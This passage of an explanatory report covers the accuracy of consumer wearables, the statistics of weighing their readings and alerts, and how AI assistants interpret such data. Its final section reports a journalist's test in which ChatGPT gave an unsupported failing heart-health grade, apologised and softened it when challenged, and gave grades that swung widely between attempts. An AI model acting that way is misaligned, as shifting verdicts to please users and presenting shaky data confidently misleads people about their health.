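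Both statements are written for clinicians and say the technology may become useful, especially for tracking blood pressure at night. Their advice is based mainly on a lack of evidence, so an assistant would overstate it by telling a user that the associations have found all cuffless watches to be inaccurate. But the advice rules out using the watch to diagnose the user who got a reading of 168/104, or to adjust anyone's tablets. According to Cohen and colleagues, many patients already use these devices without telling their doctors, so an assistant can usefully suggest that the user mention the watch to theirs.

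### Blood oxygen and skin tone

Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood absorb red and infrared light differently. A watch or ring shines both into the skin and uses the ratio of the light that returns to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Healthy people at sea level usually have a saturation of about 95% or more. An error of a few points may matter a great deal, because a falsely normal reading can lead someone with pneumonia to stay at home.

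Lepley and colleagues put the typical error in blood oxygen readings at 2 to 3 percentage points in the normal range, with worse reliability at lower levels. Doherty and colleagues found only one review of the subject, which they rated as low quality. All five of its studies tested the Apple Watch Series 6. The average difference from the comparison device was at most 2 points, but limits of agreement were as wide as −5.8 to 5.9. At those limits, a displayed 92% could correspond to 86%, which would call for urgent care, or to 98%, which would be normal.

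Those studies typically compared the device with another pulse oximeter rather than with a laboratory analysis of arterial blood. This can hide a shared error. If skin pigment makes both optical devices read 3 points too high, their readings will agree but both will be wrong.

Melanin can alter the balance of red and infrared light that returns to a pulse oximeter's sensor, which usually makes the device overestimate oxygen saturation in people with darker skin. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance, cites laboratory studies in which some oximeters performed differently in people with light and dark skin, especially at low saturations. An expert panel told the agency in 2022 that this difference puts patients with dark skin at greater risk. The panel also thought that poor blood flow to the skin explained part of the difference. The FDA also lists cold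 or thick skin, current tobacco use and nail polish as factors that can affect accuracy.

These findings come from medical oximeters, most of which clip to a fingertip. Oxygen is harder to measure at the wrist, and consumer devices have been tested much less on dark skin. The sensor performs worst when circulation is poor or oxygen is low, and seriously ill people are more likely to have both.

Testing on healthy volunteers hides all of this. The KC08's blood oxygen readings had a mean error of 0.36 points and limits of agreement of about −3 to 4, which seems good, but they did not correlate with the oximeter's readings. Almost everyone in the study had a true value near 97%, and the watch displayed about 97% for everyone. Researchers have to test a device on people with low oxygen to find out whether it can detect low oxygen.

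### Glucose

The accuracy of a glucose reading depends largely on whether the sensor breaks the skin. A continuous glucose monitor has a thin filament that sits just under the skin and reacts with glucose in the fluid there. Lepley and colleagues report an average error of 8% to 10% against laboratory tests of blood plasma. At a true level of 180 mg/dL, that is a typical error of about 14 to 18 mg/dL, though single readings can be further off. Undark (2026) describes Dexcom's Stelo as the first of these monitors that the FDA cleared for sale without a prescription.

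Some watches and rings are marketed as measuring glucose through intact skin. Researchers are working on optical methods, but Lepley and colleagues found that none has consistently matched the accuracy of a sensor with a filament. The FDA has not authorised any smartwatch to measure glucose and has warned people not to rely on such claims. A person with diabetes who takes insulin for a falsely high reading could lose consciousness from low blood sugar, and a falsely normal reading could delay treatment of a dangerous low.

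A glucose figure on a watch can come from a genuine sensor, however, because many watches display readings sent by Bluetooth from a filament sensor on the arm or abdomen. Linked data may record only that the figure came through the watch, so an assistant should ask whether the user wears a separate sensor. If they don't, the assistant should disregard the number, whether it looks normal or abnormal, and the user needs a finger-prick test or a proper monitor.

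### Heart rate

Wearables are most accurate at measuring heart rate. They use green light to detect each pulse of blood, then count the pulses. Researchers check the count against an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Lepley and colleagues report an average error of about 2 beats per minute at rest. One review in Doherty and colleagues' collection found errors of about 3% in either direction across brands, and another found that Fitbits read 3.4 beats per minute too low on average.

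Even on the KC08, resting heart rate correlated strongly with the arm monitor's reading (0.82), with a mean error of 0.6 beats per minute and limits of agreement of about −13 to 14. Blood pressure and oxygen readings from the same optical sensor, taken on the same wrists in the same session, contained no information. An assistant that trusted or dismissed the whole watch would therefore be wrong about some of its readings.

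Movement causes most errors in heart rate readings. The errors grow during hard exercise and when effort changes quickly, because the displayed rate lags behind the actual one. Several reviews in Kaplan and colleagues' collection found that accuracy was worse during cycling than during other activities. One found that a Fitbit gave consistent results on a treadmill but poor ones during tasks such as dusting, when the hand moves but the rest of the body doesn't. A loose strap, tattoos and hair also interfere with readings.

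Evidence is mixed on which users get less accurate readings. Two of the reviews reported lower accuracy in people with darker skin. Fitbits read too low in people with heart conditions and, during exercise, in adults with cystic fibrosis. An Apple Watch, however, was more accurate in people with atrial fibrillation than in those without it. One review found greater accuracy in overweight people, although Lepley and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite. These differences vary so much by device that an assistant cannot apply a general correction.

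### Sleep, heart rate variability, fitness and calories

Errors in these measures rarely cause direct harm, but users ask about them often and tend to take them literally.

**Sleep.** The reference method is polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity. A watch instead infers sleep from stillness and heart rate, so it may count a person who lies awake without moving as asleep. Wearables correctly label at least 95% of true sleep as sleep, but a device that labelled every minute as sleep would score 100%. If the wearer lay in bed for eight hours and was awake for 45 minutes, that device would also agree with the laboratory 91% of the time.

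Device estimates of total sleep time are typically off by more than 10%, and are usually too high. Devices are less accurate at identifying sleep stages. Lepley and colleagues found that they correctly identify 50% to 86% of a given stage, depending on the stage and the device. People with insomnia get some of the worst results, because they spend so much time lying still and awake. Changing a device's settings can reverse the error. Kaplan and colleagues describe Fitbits whose "normal" mode overestimated the share of time in bed spent asleep and whose "sensitive" mode underestimated it.

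Many apps combine sleep, heart rate and recent exercise into a readiness or recovery score. No reference method exists for readiness, so nobody can measure how accurate such a score is. Lepley and colleagues cite an evaluation of 14 composite scores from 10 manufacturers, which found that the manufacturers had generally published no validation of how they weight the inputs.

**Heart rate variability** is the variation in the time between heartbeats, which people use as a rough sign of stress or recovery. The reference measurement is an ECG. A watch times pulses at the wrist instead, and its readings closely match an ECG's when the wearer is at rest, but not when the wearer moves or the sensor samples too slowly. The bias stays below 2% at 100 to 200 samples a second but exceeds 20% at 40 to 50.

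Brands also use different formulas. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (Jamieson, Chico and colleagues, 2025) compares eight makers. In that comparison, Apple, Samsung and Withings report the overall spread of the intervals, while Fitbit, Oura, Polar and Whoop report differences between successive intervals. Both measures appear in milliseconds under the same name, so a user who replaces an Apple Watch with an Oura ring may see a large change even though nothing in their body has changed.

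**VO2 max** is the most oxygen a person can use during hard exercise, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. The reference method is a treadmill or bicycle test to exhaustion with a mask that analyses the breath. Most watches estimate VO2 max by comparing heart rate with running or walking speed and extrapolating to maximum effort.

Doherty and colleagues report a meta-analysis of VO2 max estimates from 14 studies and 403 people. Estimates made during exercise had almost no average bias, but their limits of agreement were about 10 ml/kg/min either way, so a displayed 40 could mean a true value between 30 and 50. Estimates made at rest were 2.2 ml/kg/min too high on average, with limits from −13 to 17. Estimates are less accurate for very fit people. They also depend on the weight in the user's profile, so someone who has gained 8 kg without updating the app may get a score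 that is too high.

**Calories burned.** Researchers measure energy use from the gases a person breathes or, over several days, from how the body clears specially labelled water. Watches estimate it from heart rate, movement and the user's profile. Errors frequently exceed 10% to 20%, and one review in Kaplan and colleagues' collection reported average errors of 14% to 211% for the Apple Watch, with larger errors in heavier people.

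Errors in calorie estimates are unpredictable in direction. HealthDay's *Smartwatches significantly overestimate how many calories are burned* (2026) covered a July study that tested four recent watches during exercise, each on 44 to 52 people. The study found a significant average bias in three of the watches. Older reviews found underestimates for some devices and activities. An assistant therefore can't correct the figure by subtracting a fixed percentage, and a user who eats an extra calorie for every one the watch shows as burned may gain weight or go hungry.

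### Are trends more trustworthy than single values?

Lepley and colleagues, like many researchers, advise using wearables to track one person's changes over time rather than to establish exact values. This advice is often sound because a constant bias cancels out when readings are compared. But it holds only if the bias is constant, the device responds to real change, and the change is larger than the random error.

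Resting heart rate meets these conditions well. The average error is about 2 beats per minute, so a week-long rise from 58 to 70 is very unlikely to come from the sensor alone. Overnight heart rate variability is also reasonable to follow on one device, because the user is still and the formula doesn't change.

Blood pressure readings from a watch with an inflatable cuff are accurate enough to rely on only when averaged. Suppose a user's reading drops from 168 to 150 mmHg after they start tablets. If most of the scatter that Attar found is random, two single readings can differ by as much as 28 mmHg without any real change, so the drop is weak evidence of one. Averaging 14 readings before and 14 after would shrink that margin to about 8 mmHg, and a drop of 18 between the averages would then be evidence of a real change.

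The KC08 can't track changes in blood pressure at all. Its readings are steady because they don't follow the wearer's pressure, so a user whose pressure was climbing would see a flat trend line and be reassured. Better cuffless devices have some evidence of tracking. The sensor that Proença and colleagues tested followed the fall in pressure at night, but the test covered only one day after a careful calibration, and users want to know about months. Over that time, each new calibration can shift the whole trend line up or down, and so can an unannounced software update. *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* endorses cuffless devices for following trends, but the evidence doesn't support using a particular model that way until it has passed something like the FDA draft's change test.

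Short trends are also hard to interpret because blood pressure itself varies from night to night. *Validation of ring-type cuffless blood pressure (BP) monitoring device* cites a finding that only half of patients showed the same night-time pattern when they repeated a 24-hour recording with a conventional cuff. A watch that shows a normal night-time dip on Monday and none on Tuesday may be correct both times, but the user still couldn't conclude much from the difference.

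Whether trends in the remaining measures are reliable depends on what changed. A sleep tracker can show that somebody now goes to bed an hour earlier, but it may miss an improvement in insomnia because it was already counting much of the time they lay awake as sleep. VO2 max estimates follow a person's fitness reasonably well over months if the weight in their profile is current. Calorie trends become unreliable when the user switches from walking to cycling, because the size of the error differs between activities.

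| Measure | Typical error | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, cuffless | Mean systolic error of 0.3 to 7.8 mmHg across studies; single readings, and even averages over many days, can be more than 20 off | Checking with a validated upper-arm cuff. It can't diagnose or rule out high blood pressure, or guide medication. |
| Blood pressure, watch with inflatable cuff | Little bias in one model; single systolic readings up to about 20 mmHg off | Repeating the reading while seated. Averages from a validated model are worth showing to a clinician. |
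| Blood oxygen | 2 to 3 points near normal, with limits of about 6 either way; worse at low levels, and often too high on darker skin | Rechecking with a medical oximeter. A normal value can't rule out low oxygen in someone with symptoms. |
| Glucose, sensor under the skin | 8% to 10% on average | Following patterns after meals and exercise; treatment only where the device's labelling allows it |
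| Glucose, through intact skin | No reliable figure | None |
| Heart rate | About 2 beats per minute at rest; larger during movement | Following resting heart rate over weeks and roughly judging effort |
| Sleep | Total time usually off by more than 10%; 50% to 86% of each stage correctly identified | Reviewing bedtimes and habits, but not diagnosing a sleep disorder |
| Heart rate variability | Small at rest with a fast sensor; over 20% with a slow one | Comparing a person's own overnight values on the same device |
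| Estimated VO2 max | 5% to 13% on average; about 10 units either way for one person | Roughly placing fitness and following it over months |
| Calories burned | Often more than 10% to 20%, in either direction | Comparing effort between similar workouts, but not setting food intake |

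## How far a reading should change an estimate

An assistant that knows the typical size of a watch's errors still has to combine that knowledge with what it already knew about the user. Statisticians do this by giving less weight to more uncertain sources of information. All blood pressures in the worked examples are systolic, and the numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

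### Weighing a single number

Suppose the assistant knows little about a user beyond their age. Among people like them, usual systolic pressure averages 125 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 15. Statisticians call this starting estimate the **prior**. The user's watch has no bias, its errors have a standard deviation of 12, and it shows 150.

If many such people wore this watch, their readings would vary because their true pressures differ, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 225, and because the watch makes errors, with a variance of 144. These two sources of variation are independent, so their variances add up to 369. True differences between people account for 225 of that, or 61%, so on average 61% of the gap between a reading and 125 is real. The user's reading is 25 above the prior, so the best estimate is about 15 above it, or 140.

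For a prior with mean m and variance s², and an unbiased device with error variance e², the general rule is:

new estimate = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (reading − m)

The fraction in square brackets is the weight given to the reading. If the watch's errors had a standard deviation of only 8, the weight would rise to 78% and the estimate to about 145. The reading also reduces the standard deviation of the estimate, from 15 to about 9 with the first watch and about 7 with the more accurate one.

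To estimate the user's usual blood pressure, the assistant should include natural variation as well as sensor error in the error variance. Blood pressure changes from minute to minute, so a single reading from even a perfect watch would usually differ from the user's average. If sensor error has a standard deviation of 8 mmHg and natural variation has one of 9 mmHg, the combined standard deviation is about 12 mmHg.

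The prior can matter as much as the device. Here is what 168 on the first watch would mean for three users:

| User | Prior (mean ± standard deviation) | Weight of the reading | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult with no known history | 125 ± 15 | 61% | 151 |
| A 24-year-old with earlier readings near 115 | 115 ± 6 | 20% | 126 |
| A user on tablets who got 165 from an arm cuff last week | 160 ± 10 | 41% | 163 |

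The 24-year-old's result depends on the small standard deviation of 6, which the assistant should use only if the earlier readings are reliable. If they came from the same watch, or from a school medical six years ago, the assistant should use a wider prior and give the new reading more weight, because being too sure of its prior will lead it to dismiss signs of real disease.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

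If errors are independent, averaging n readings divides the error variance by n. Averaging four readings halves the standard deviation from 12 to 6, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 3. Averaging does not reduce bias.

An assistant can subtract a watch's bias if that bias is known. Usually the only information available is that watches of this kind read too high on some people and too low on others. The assistant can then treat the unknown bias as a second source of variance, b², which averaging does not reduce. If the random variance of a single reading is r², the average of n readings has an error variance of b² + r²/n.

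The table below is based on the prior of 125 ± 15 and an assumed average reading of 150. In the middle column, all of the watch's error is random. In the last column, the same total error consists of bias with a standard deviation of 8 and random error with a standard deviation of 9.

| Number of readings | Estimate if all error is random | Estimate if part of it is bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140.2 | 140.2 |
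| 4 | 146.6 | 143.2 |
| 16 | 149.0 | 144.1 |
| Unlimited | 150.0 | 144.5 |

When the device is biased, sixteen readings move the estimate less than 1 mmHg further than four do. A single reading from another device would add more, because the second device doesn't share the first one's bias. Repeating a reading within a few minutes is also less useful than the formula suggests, because the strap position and the user's mood are the same and so the errors aren't independent.

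Some devices have a bias that depends on the true pressure. In *Smartwatch-Based Blood Pressure Measurement Demonstrates Insufficient Accuracy*, 40 patients wore a Samsung Galaxy Watch Active 2 on one arm and a 24-hour cuff monitor on the other. The watch read too high when systolic pressure was low and too low when it was high. The weighting formula doesn't fit such a device, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the true pressure.

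Applying it anyway could push the estimate the wrong way. Suppose a watch shows only half of any difference from 125, with a random error of 6. The best estimate after a reading of 150 is then about 155, which is higher than the reading. An assistant that moved the figure down towards 125 would be shrinking a difference that the watch had already halved. The same can happen when a device uses the wearer's age and weight, because its output may already be pulled towards the average for such people.

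### When nobody has tested the device

For an unvalidated device, the assistant has no error figure to put into the formula. It can calculate the estimate twice, once assuming the device is accurate and once assuming it is inaccurate, then average the two results, weighting each by how likely its assumption is. This is better than guessing a middling error figure.

A reading also affects how likely it is that the device is accurate. Suppose that half of such watches are good, with an error standard deviation of 8, and half are poor, with an error standard deviation of 25. For someone from a population centred on 125, a poor watch would show 190 more often than a good one, so a reading of 190 is evidence that the watch is poor.

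| Reading | Estimate if the watch is known to be good | Chance that the watch is good, given the reading | Estimate for the unknown watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 144.5 | 46% | 137.5 |
| 168 | 158.5 | 17% | 140.2 |
| 190 | 175.6 | 1% | 142.7 |

The estimate keeps rising with the reading from a good watch, but with a watch of unknown quality it hardly moves after 150, because each extra point makes a fault more likely. Similarly, it is common sense to suspect a fault when a bathroom scale shows 400 kg.

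The 1% in the last row is too low, because very high blood pressure is more common than a bell curve centred on 125 would suggest. The estimate of 140 after a reading of 168 is an average of two possibilities. There is a 17% chance that the watch is good and the pressure is about 158, and an 83% chance that the watch is poor and the pressure is about 136. How small a chance of serious illness should prompt action is a separate question, which the assistant can't answer from the average alone.

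The starting odds of 50:50 that the watch is accurate are a guess, because nobody knows what share of consumer devices are accurate. Asking which watch the user has, or whether they have ever compared it with an arm cuff, can change those odds a lot.

A watch can also work well for one user and poorly for another. *Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using Multimodal ECG-PPG Fusion* (2026) reports that an experimental algorithm, developed on data from 40 people who wore a Google Pixel Watch, had larger errors in people with obesity.

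### Changes from the user's own baseline

If a watch's bias is constant, it cancels out when two readings from that watch are compared, so the change can be far more certain than the level. Suppose the bias is unknown, with a standard deviation of 12, and the random error in a weekly average has a standard deviation of 3. If the weekly average rises from 138 to 150, the 150 has a typical error of about 12. The rise of 12 has a typical error of only about 4, because it contains random error from both averages but no bias.

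Estimating a change also requires a prior. Most people's usual blood pressure doesn't move by 12 mmHg in a month, so part of the apparent rise is probably noise. If real changes over a month have a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, the formula gives the observed rise a weight of 67%, which makes the estimated true rise about 8 mmHg. The assistant could then tell the user with some confidence that their pressure has gone up, but could say much less about whether it is now high.

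The calculation fails if the bias changes between the two weeks. Recalibration can change it, and so can the gradual drift within individual users that *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026), a review of optical methods, describes. Drift has more time to build up over months, so last week's readings are a safer baseline than last spring's. A watch that shows only half of any departure from 125 would also show only half of a real rise.

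### Yes-or-no alerts

An alert doesn't include a measurement, so the assistant needs the device's sensitivity and specificity and the condition's base rate to interpret it. Bayes' rule combines the three, and the easiest way to apply it is to count people. One example is a group of 1,000 people, 20% of whom have high blood pressure, using a watch with 40% sensitivity and 92% specificity.

- Of the 200 people with high blood pressure, 80 get an alert and 120 don't.
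- Of the 800 people without it, 64 get a false alert and 736 don't.

The watch alerts 144 people in all, and 80 of them have high blood pressure. An alert is therefore right about 56% of the time. Of the 856 people who get no alert, 120 have high blood pressure, so getting no alert lowers the probability only from 20% to 14%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An alert multiplies the odds by the **likelihood ratio**, the share of ill people who get an alert divided by the share of healthy people who get one. Here the ratio is 40% divided by 8%, or 5, so the odds become 1.25, a probability of 56%. The absence of an alert multiplies the odds by 60% divided by 92%, or 0.65.

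High sensitivity alone doesn't make a result useful. The Samsung watch compared with the 24-hour monitor had a sensitivity of 83% for high blood pressure but a specificity of 41%, so a high result has a likelihood ratio of 1.4. That would raise a 20% probability of high blood pressure to just 26%.

### A hypertension alert with published figures

Apple's hypertension notification, which the FDA cleared in September 2025, is similar to the worked example. The watch records a minute of pulse signal about every two hours while the wearer is awake and still. It scores each recording for signs of hypertension and sends an alert if the average score over 30 days passes a threshold. It never displays a blood pressure. The feature is for people aged 22 or over who aren't pregnant and have no diagnosis of hypertension. An assistant therefore can't infer anything useful from the absence of an alert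 if the user is pregnant or first put the watch on last week.

To validate the feature, Apple (2025) enrolled 2,229 people and had enough data to analyse 1,863. Participants measured their blood pressure with an arm cuff twice a day for 30 days, and Apple counted an average of at least 130 systolic or 80 diastolic as hypertension. The watch alerted 241 of the 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It gave no alert to 1,179 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, a specificity of 92.3%. These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 5.3 for an alert and 0.64 for no alert.

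The sensitivity is low partly because Apple set the threshold to keep false alerts rare. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced more false alerts. The watch caught 54% of people who averaged at least 135 systolic or 85 diastolic, compared with 30% of those with milder hypertension.

Many of the false alerts weren't far wrong. Of the 99 people without hypertension who got one, 53 had blood pressure in the elevated range just below the cutoff. The share of correct alerts falls if only the more severe stage counts. Of the 340 alerts in the study, 71% went to people with hypertension of any stage, and 151 (44%) went to people with the more severe stage.

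Jordana Cohen, Adam Bress and colleagues applied Apple's figures to a national survey of US adults who were unaware of having hypertension, in a research letter published in JAMA in February 2026. Overall, MedTech Dive reports, about 69% of people who got an alert would have hypertension, as would about 21% of those who got none. The University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) breaks the results down by group:

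| Group | Probability of hypertension beforehand | After an alert | With no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

A 65-year-old whose smartwatch has not given a hypertension alert is still more than twice as likely to have hypertension as a typical adult under 30. For the older group, the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (2026) puts the probability of hypertension at 76% to 86% after an alert and 29% to 39% without one (95% confidence intervals).

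Those intervals don't cover every source of uncertainty. The letter seems to have used the same sensitivity and specificity for every group, because a single pair of likelihood ratios reproduces all the results almost exactly. But Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60 and in those with a lower body mass index. The absence of an alert is therefore probably even less informative for young users than the table implies.

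An assistant can also mistakenly count one piece of evidence twice. If a watch sends a hypertension alert and an app then estimates a systolic pressure of 150 mmHg from the same optical signal, the two results may share the same fault. Multiplying the odds once for each would overstate the evidence for hypertension. A reading from an arm cuff would count as separate evidence because it doesn't depend on that signal.

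### Google's hypertension study of November 2026

*Opportunistically Detecting Signs of Hypertension on a Consumer Smartwatch*, published in Nature by Di Achille, Cai, Wu and colleagues on 5 November 2026, describes a system that estimates the probability that the wearer has hypertension, rather than blood pressure itself. Google Research introduced the system the same day in *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors*. It turns 15-second segments of pulse and movement signals into numerical features, averages them over several days to reduce noise, and combines the result with the wearer's height.

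The researchers tested the watch on 196 people, with 24-hour cuff monitoring as the reference method. Nature Portfolio's *技術：高血圧を検知できるスマートウォッチ*, a press summary in Japanese, gives a sensitivity of 65.8% for the watch and 55.3% for a standard cuff measurement in a doctor's office. Both had a specificity of 90%. The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant. The percentages fit a sample in which 76 people had hypertension and the watch detected 50 of them, while the office cuff detected 42.

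These results suggest that a watch worn for several days did about as well as a single office check, which is itself a weak test. Yesil (2026), in *Smartwatch AI Outperforms In-Clinic Hypertension Screening*, claimed that the watch did better, but a difference of eight people is too small to support that.

Yesil also reports that 80.6% of the watch's positive results were right, but that figure depends on the sample, in which nearly 40% had hypertension. If 20% of people had hypertension, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that about 62% of positive results were right, and a negative result would lower a user's probability of hypertension from 20% to about 9%. The trial excluded people who had known cardiovascular disease or took blood pressure medication, so these figures don't apply to a user who wants to know whether their tablets work.

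A higher figure of 96.7% comes from a second analysis, which IT之家's *谷歌AI新研究* (2026) describes as a confirmatory test for people whose first screening was high. Most of them already had hypertension. The reported percentages fit a group of 48 people, 37 of them with hypertension, in which the watch gave 30 positive results, one of them false. An assistant that quoted 96.7% to a healthy 30-year-old would overstate the chance that a positive result was correct, because the figure depends on how common hypertension was in the group tested.

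Google's sensitivity also can't be compared directly with Apple's 41%. Apple checked its watch against a month of home readings and tested many more people with mild hypertension, while Google used a day of automatic monitoring and a much smaller sample. According to IT之家, Google's research underlies the blood pressure trends feature in its health app.

### Irregular-rhythm alerts: one study, several success rates

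Atrial fibrillation often comes and goes, which makes alerts for it harder to check than alerts for high blood pressure. In two very large studies, researchers followed up atrial fibrillation alerts by mailing people an ECG patch, an adhesive monitor that records the heart's rhythm for about a week.

Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues studied the Apple Watch in 419,297 people without known atrial fibrillation (*Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, 2019). Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 of them (0.52%) received an alert. Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues did the same for Fitbit devices in 455,699 people, with funding from Fitbit (*Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices*, 2022). Over a median of 122 days, 4,728 of them (1%) received an alert.

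In both studies most people dropped out between the alert and the patch. Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) reports that in the Apple study 945 people attended a first video visit, 658 were due a patch and 450 returned one for analysis. The share of "confirmed" alerts depends on which of these groups is the denominator.

| People counted | Apple study | Fitbit study |
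|---|---|---|
| Everyone who received an alert | 153 of 2,161 (7%) | 340 of 4,728 (7%) |
| Those who attended a first visit | 153 of 945 (16%) | 340 of 1,671 (20%) |
| Those who returned a usable patch | 153 of 450 (34%) | 340 of 1,057 (32%) |
| Those with another alert while wearing the patch | 72 of 86 (84%) | 221 of 225 (98%) |

The first two rows count everyone who never wore a patch as free of the condition, so they don't measure accuracy. Dinerstein, in *Wearables*, makes the mistake of treating such figures as accuracy rates when he concludes that four out of five Apple alerts were false alarms. In the Fitbit study, 27% of people who received an alert, skipped the study's video visit and later returned the survey reported a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, compared with about 1% of respondents who had received no alert. People with a diagnosis may have been more willing to reply,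 but the untested group clearly contained many true cases.

Timing explains most of the gap between the last two rows. In the Fitbit study, participants started wearing the patch a median of 18.6 days after the alert. Among people whose patch did find atrial fibrillation, the median share of time spent in it was only 7%. Someone whose atrial fibrillation set off the watch in March could easily have no episode during a week of wearing the patch in April. Lubitz and colleagues therefore think 32% underestimates how many of the people they tested had the condition. The *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management*, from international heart-rhythm societies, offers a similar explanation for Apple's 34%.

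The last row compares the watch and the patch at the same moment, which avoids the delay. But everyone in it had already received one alert, and atrial fibrillation was far more common among them than among ordinary wearers, which raises the share of correct alerts. Lubitz and colleagues acknowledge that a first alert in the general population may be correct less than 98% of the time.

Specificity also differs between these groups. During the patch week, the Fitbit gave false alerts to 1.6% of the people without atrial fibrillation. If ordinary users had false alerts at that weekly rate, roughly a quarter would have received one over the four months, but only 1% received any alert. People who have had one false alert are probably prone to more, perhaps because of harmless extra beats, so an assistant can't apply one group's specificity to the other.

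At least a third of people with a first alert would therefore probably have atrial fibrillation confirmed if they wore a patch, and the true share with the condition is likely to be higher. Lubitz and colleagues cite studies in which two-week patches found it in at most about 5% of adults without an alert. A normal patch result some weeks after an alert makes atrial fibrillation less likely but doesn't prove that the alert was false. An ECG taken while the watch is detecting an irregular rhythm is much stronger evidence either way.

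The two alerts aren't interchangeable. *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* reports that Apple's algorithm looked for at least five irregular one-minute samples out of six within 48 hours, while Fitbit's required at least 30 minutes of continuous irregular rhythm. Fitbit's stricter rule may partly explain its higher figure, although the studies also recruited different people.

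The lack of an alert is also weak evidence that a user doesn't have atrial fibrillation. During the patch week, the Fitbit missed about a third of the people who had it. The Fitbit analyses the pulse only when the wearer is still, and 76% of first detections that week came during sleep. An assistant should give even less weight to the lack of an alert if the user charges the watch overnight. That user may be among the 22% whose atrial fibrillation appeared only while they were awake.

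### Where the calculations break down

Most of these calculations need an error figure for the device. Few devices have a published one, and it was usually measured in easier conditions than the user's. An assistant should therefore treat a maker's figure as a lower limit on the error. It also shouldn't give a user an estimate as precise as 140.2, because the inputs aren't that precise.

Errors also don't always follow a bell curve. A watch may be within 8 mmHg most of the time but off by 50 when the strap slips. The simple formula would still move the estimate 78% of the way from the prior to that bad reading. Modeling readings as a mixture of normal and failed measurements handles this better, as does taking the median of several readings, which one bad value barely affects.

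The hardest problem is that people don't take or share readings at random. If a user's readings have a standard deviation of 12, the highest of a dozen will on average be about 20 above their mean. A user who reports only the highest reading of the day, 168, may therefore have an average near 148 on the watch. Asking for all the readings removes this distortion better than any change to the weight given to the single reading.

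People also measure more when they feel unwell, and this has two opposite effects. Pain and worry temporarily raise blood pressure, so a reading taken during a headache tends to overstate the user's usual level. But a person with symptoms is more likely to be ill than the average wearer, so a prior based on healthy people will understate their risk. If a ring shows an oxygen level of 91%, a poor signal is a likely explanation when the wearer feels well. The same reading is much more credible when the wearer has a fever and is short of breath, because low oxygen was already plausible before the measurement.

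## How AI assistants handle device readings now

To weigh the 168/104 reading well, an assistant would have to ask about the watch, look up how accurate it is and say how uncertain the result is. No published study appears to have tested this directly by giving assistants the same reading from devices of different quality. The nearest evidence comes from one journalist's experiment and four studies of related tasks, all from 2026. Most of them used models that newer ones have surpassed, so they show which failures to look for in a current assistant but not how often those failures occur.

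### A decade of Apple Watch data

The fullest account of an assistant interpreting one person's device data is Geoffrey Fowler's January 2026 Washington Post column, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. Fowler gave ChatGPT Health, then open only to a waiting list, access to his Apple Health record of 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. When he asked for recommendations and red flags, ChatGPT praised his sleep and activity but told him to see his doctor about a "notable increase" in resting heart rate. It gave him an F when he then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity.

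Fowler asked ChatGPT whether he deserved a failing grade. ChatGPT apologised, called the grade a blunt readout of device data alone, and offered what it said would be a more useful score if he connected his medical records. After he connected them, ChatGPT gave him a D.

Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F and put his risk of a heart attack so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for a fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who studies AI in medicine, called the analysis "baseless". To look more closely at Fowler's heart, his doctor ordered a blood test that neither ChatGPT nor Claude had suggested. It included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease.

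ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, which doctors routinely use to estimate the risk of heart disease, but it based much of its negative verdict on the watch's estimate of VO2 max. Independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates can be an average of 13% too low, so a true value of 45 would appear as about 39. The error for one person can be larger. ChatGPT also put weight on heart rate variability, which Topol thought too imprecise to be the main basis for a grade.

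ChatGPT also treated swings in Fowler's resting heart rate as a clear signal about his health, even though they occurred whenever he got a new Apple Watch, which suggests that the watches measured it differently. The intermediary program that Kodathala and colleagues built avoids this mistake by restarting the baseline whenever the device changes. It's unclear from the column whether the "notable increase" that ChatGPT flagged at the start was one of these swings. An assistant should rule out that possibility before it tells anyone to see a doctor.

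When Fowler repeated the question about his heart and longevity, the grade rose to a C, and over further attempts it varied between an F and a B. Across conversations, ChatGPT failed to retain his age, his gender and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes left his recent blood tests out of the analysis. OpenAI told him that it couldn't reproduce the swings, that ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Only beta users had the feature at the time, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report*.

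Claude, which had just gained access to the same kind of data, gave Fowler a C. It graded his VO2 max a D+ without questioning the estimate enough, and its overall grade varied between a C and a B- across repeated requests. Anthropic replied that chatbot outputs inherently vary and that Claude can offer only general context for health data, not a personal clinical analysis.

Fowler had better results with narrower requests. He liked using ChatGPT to plot his data and to ask how his activity had changed after he had children. Those requests involve comparing data within one record, while grading heart health also requires judging which measurements to trust.

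### What one user's test can show

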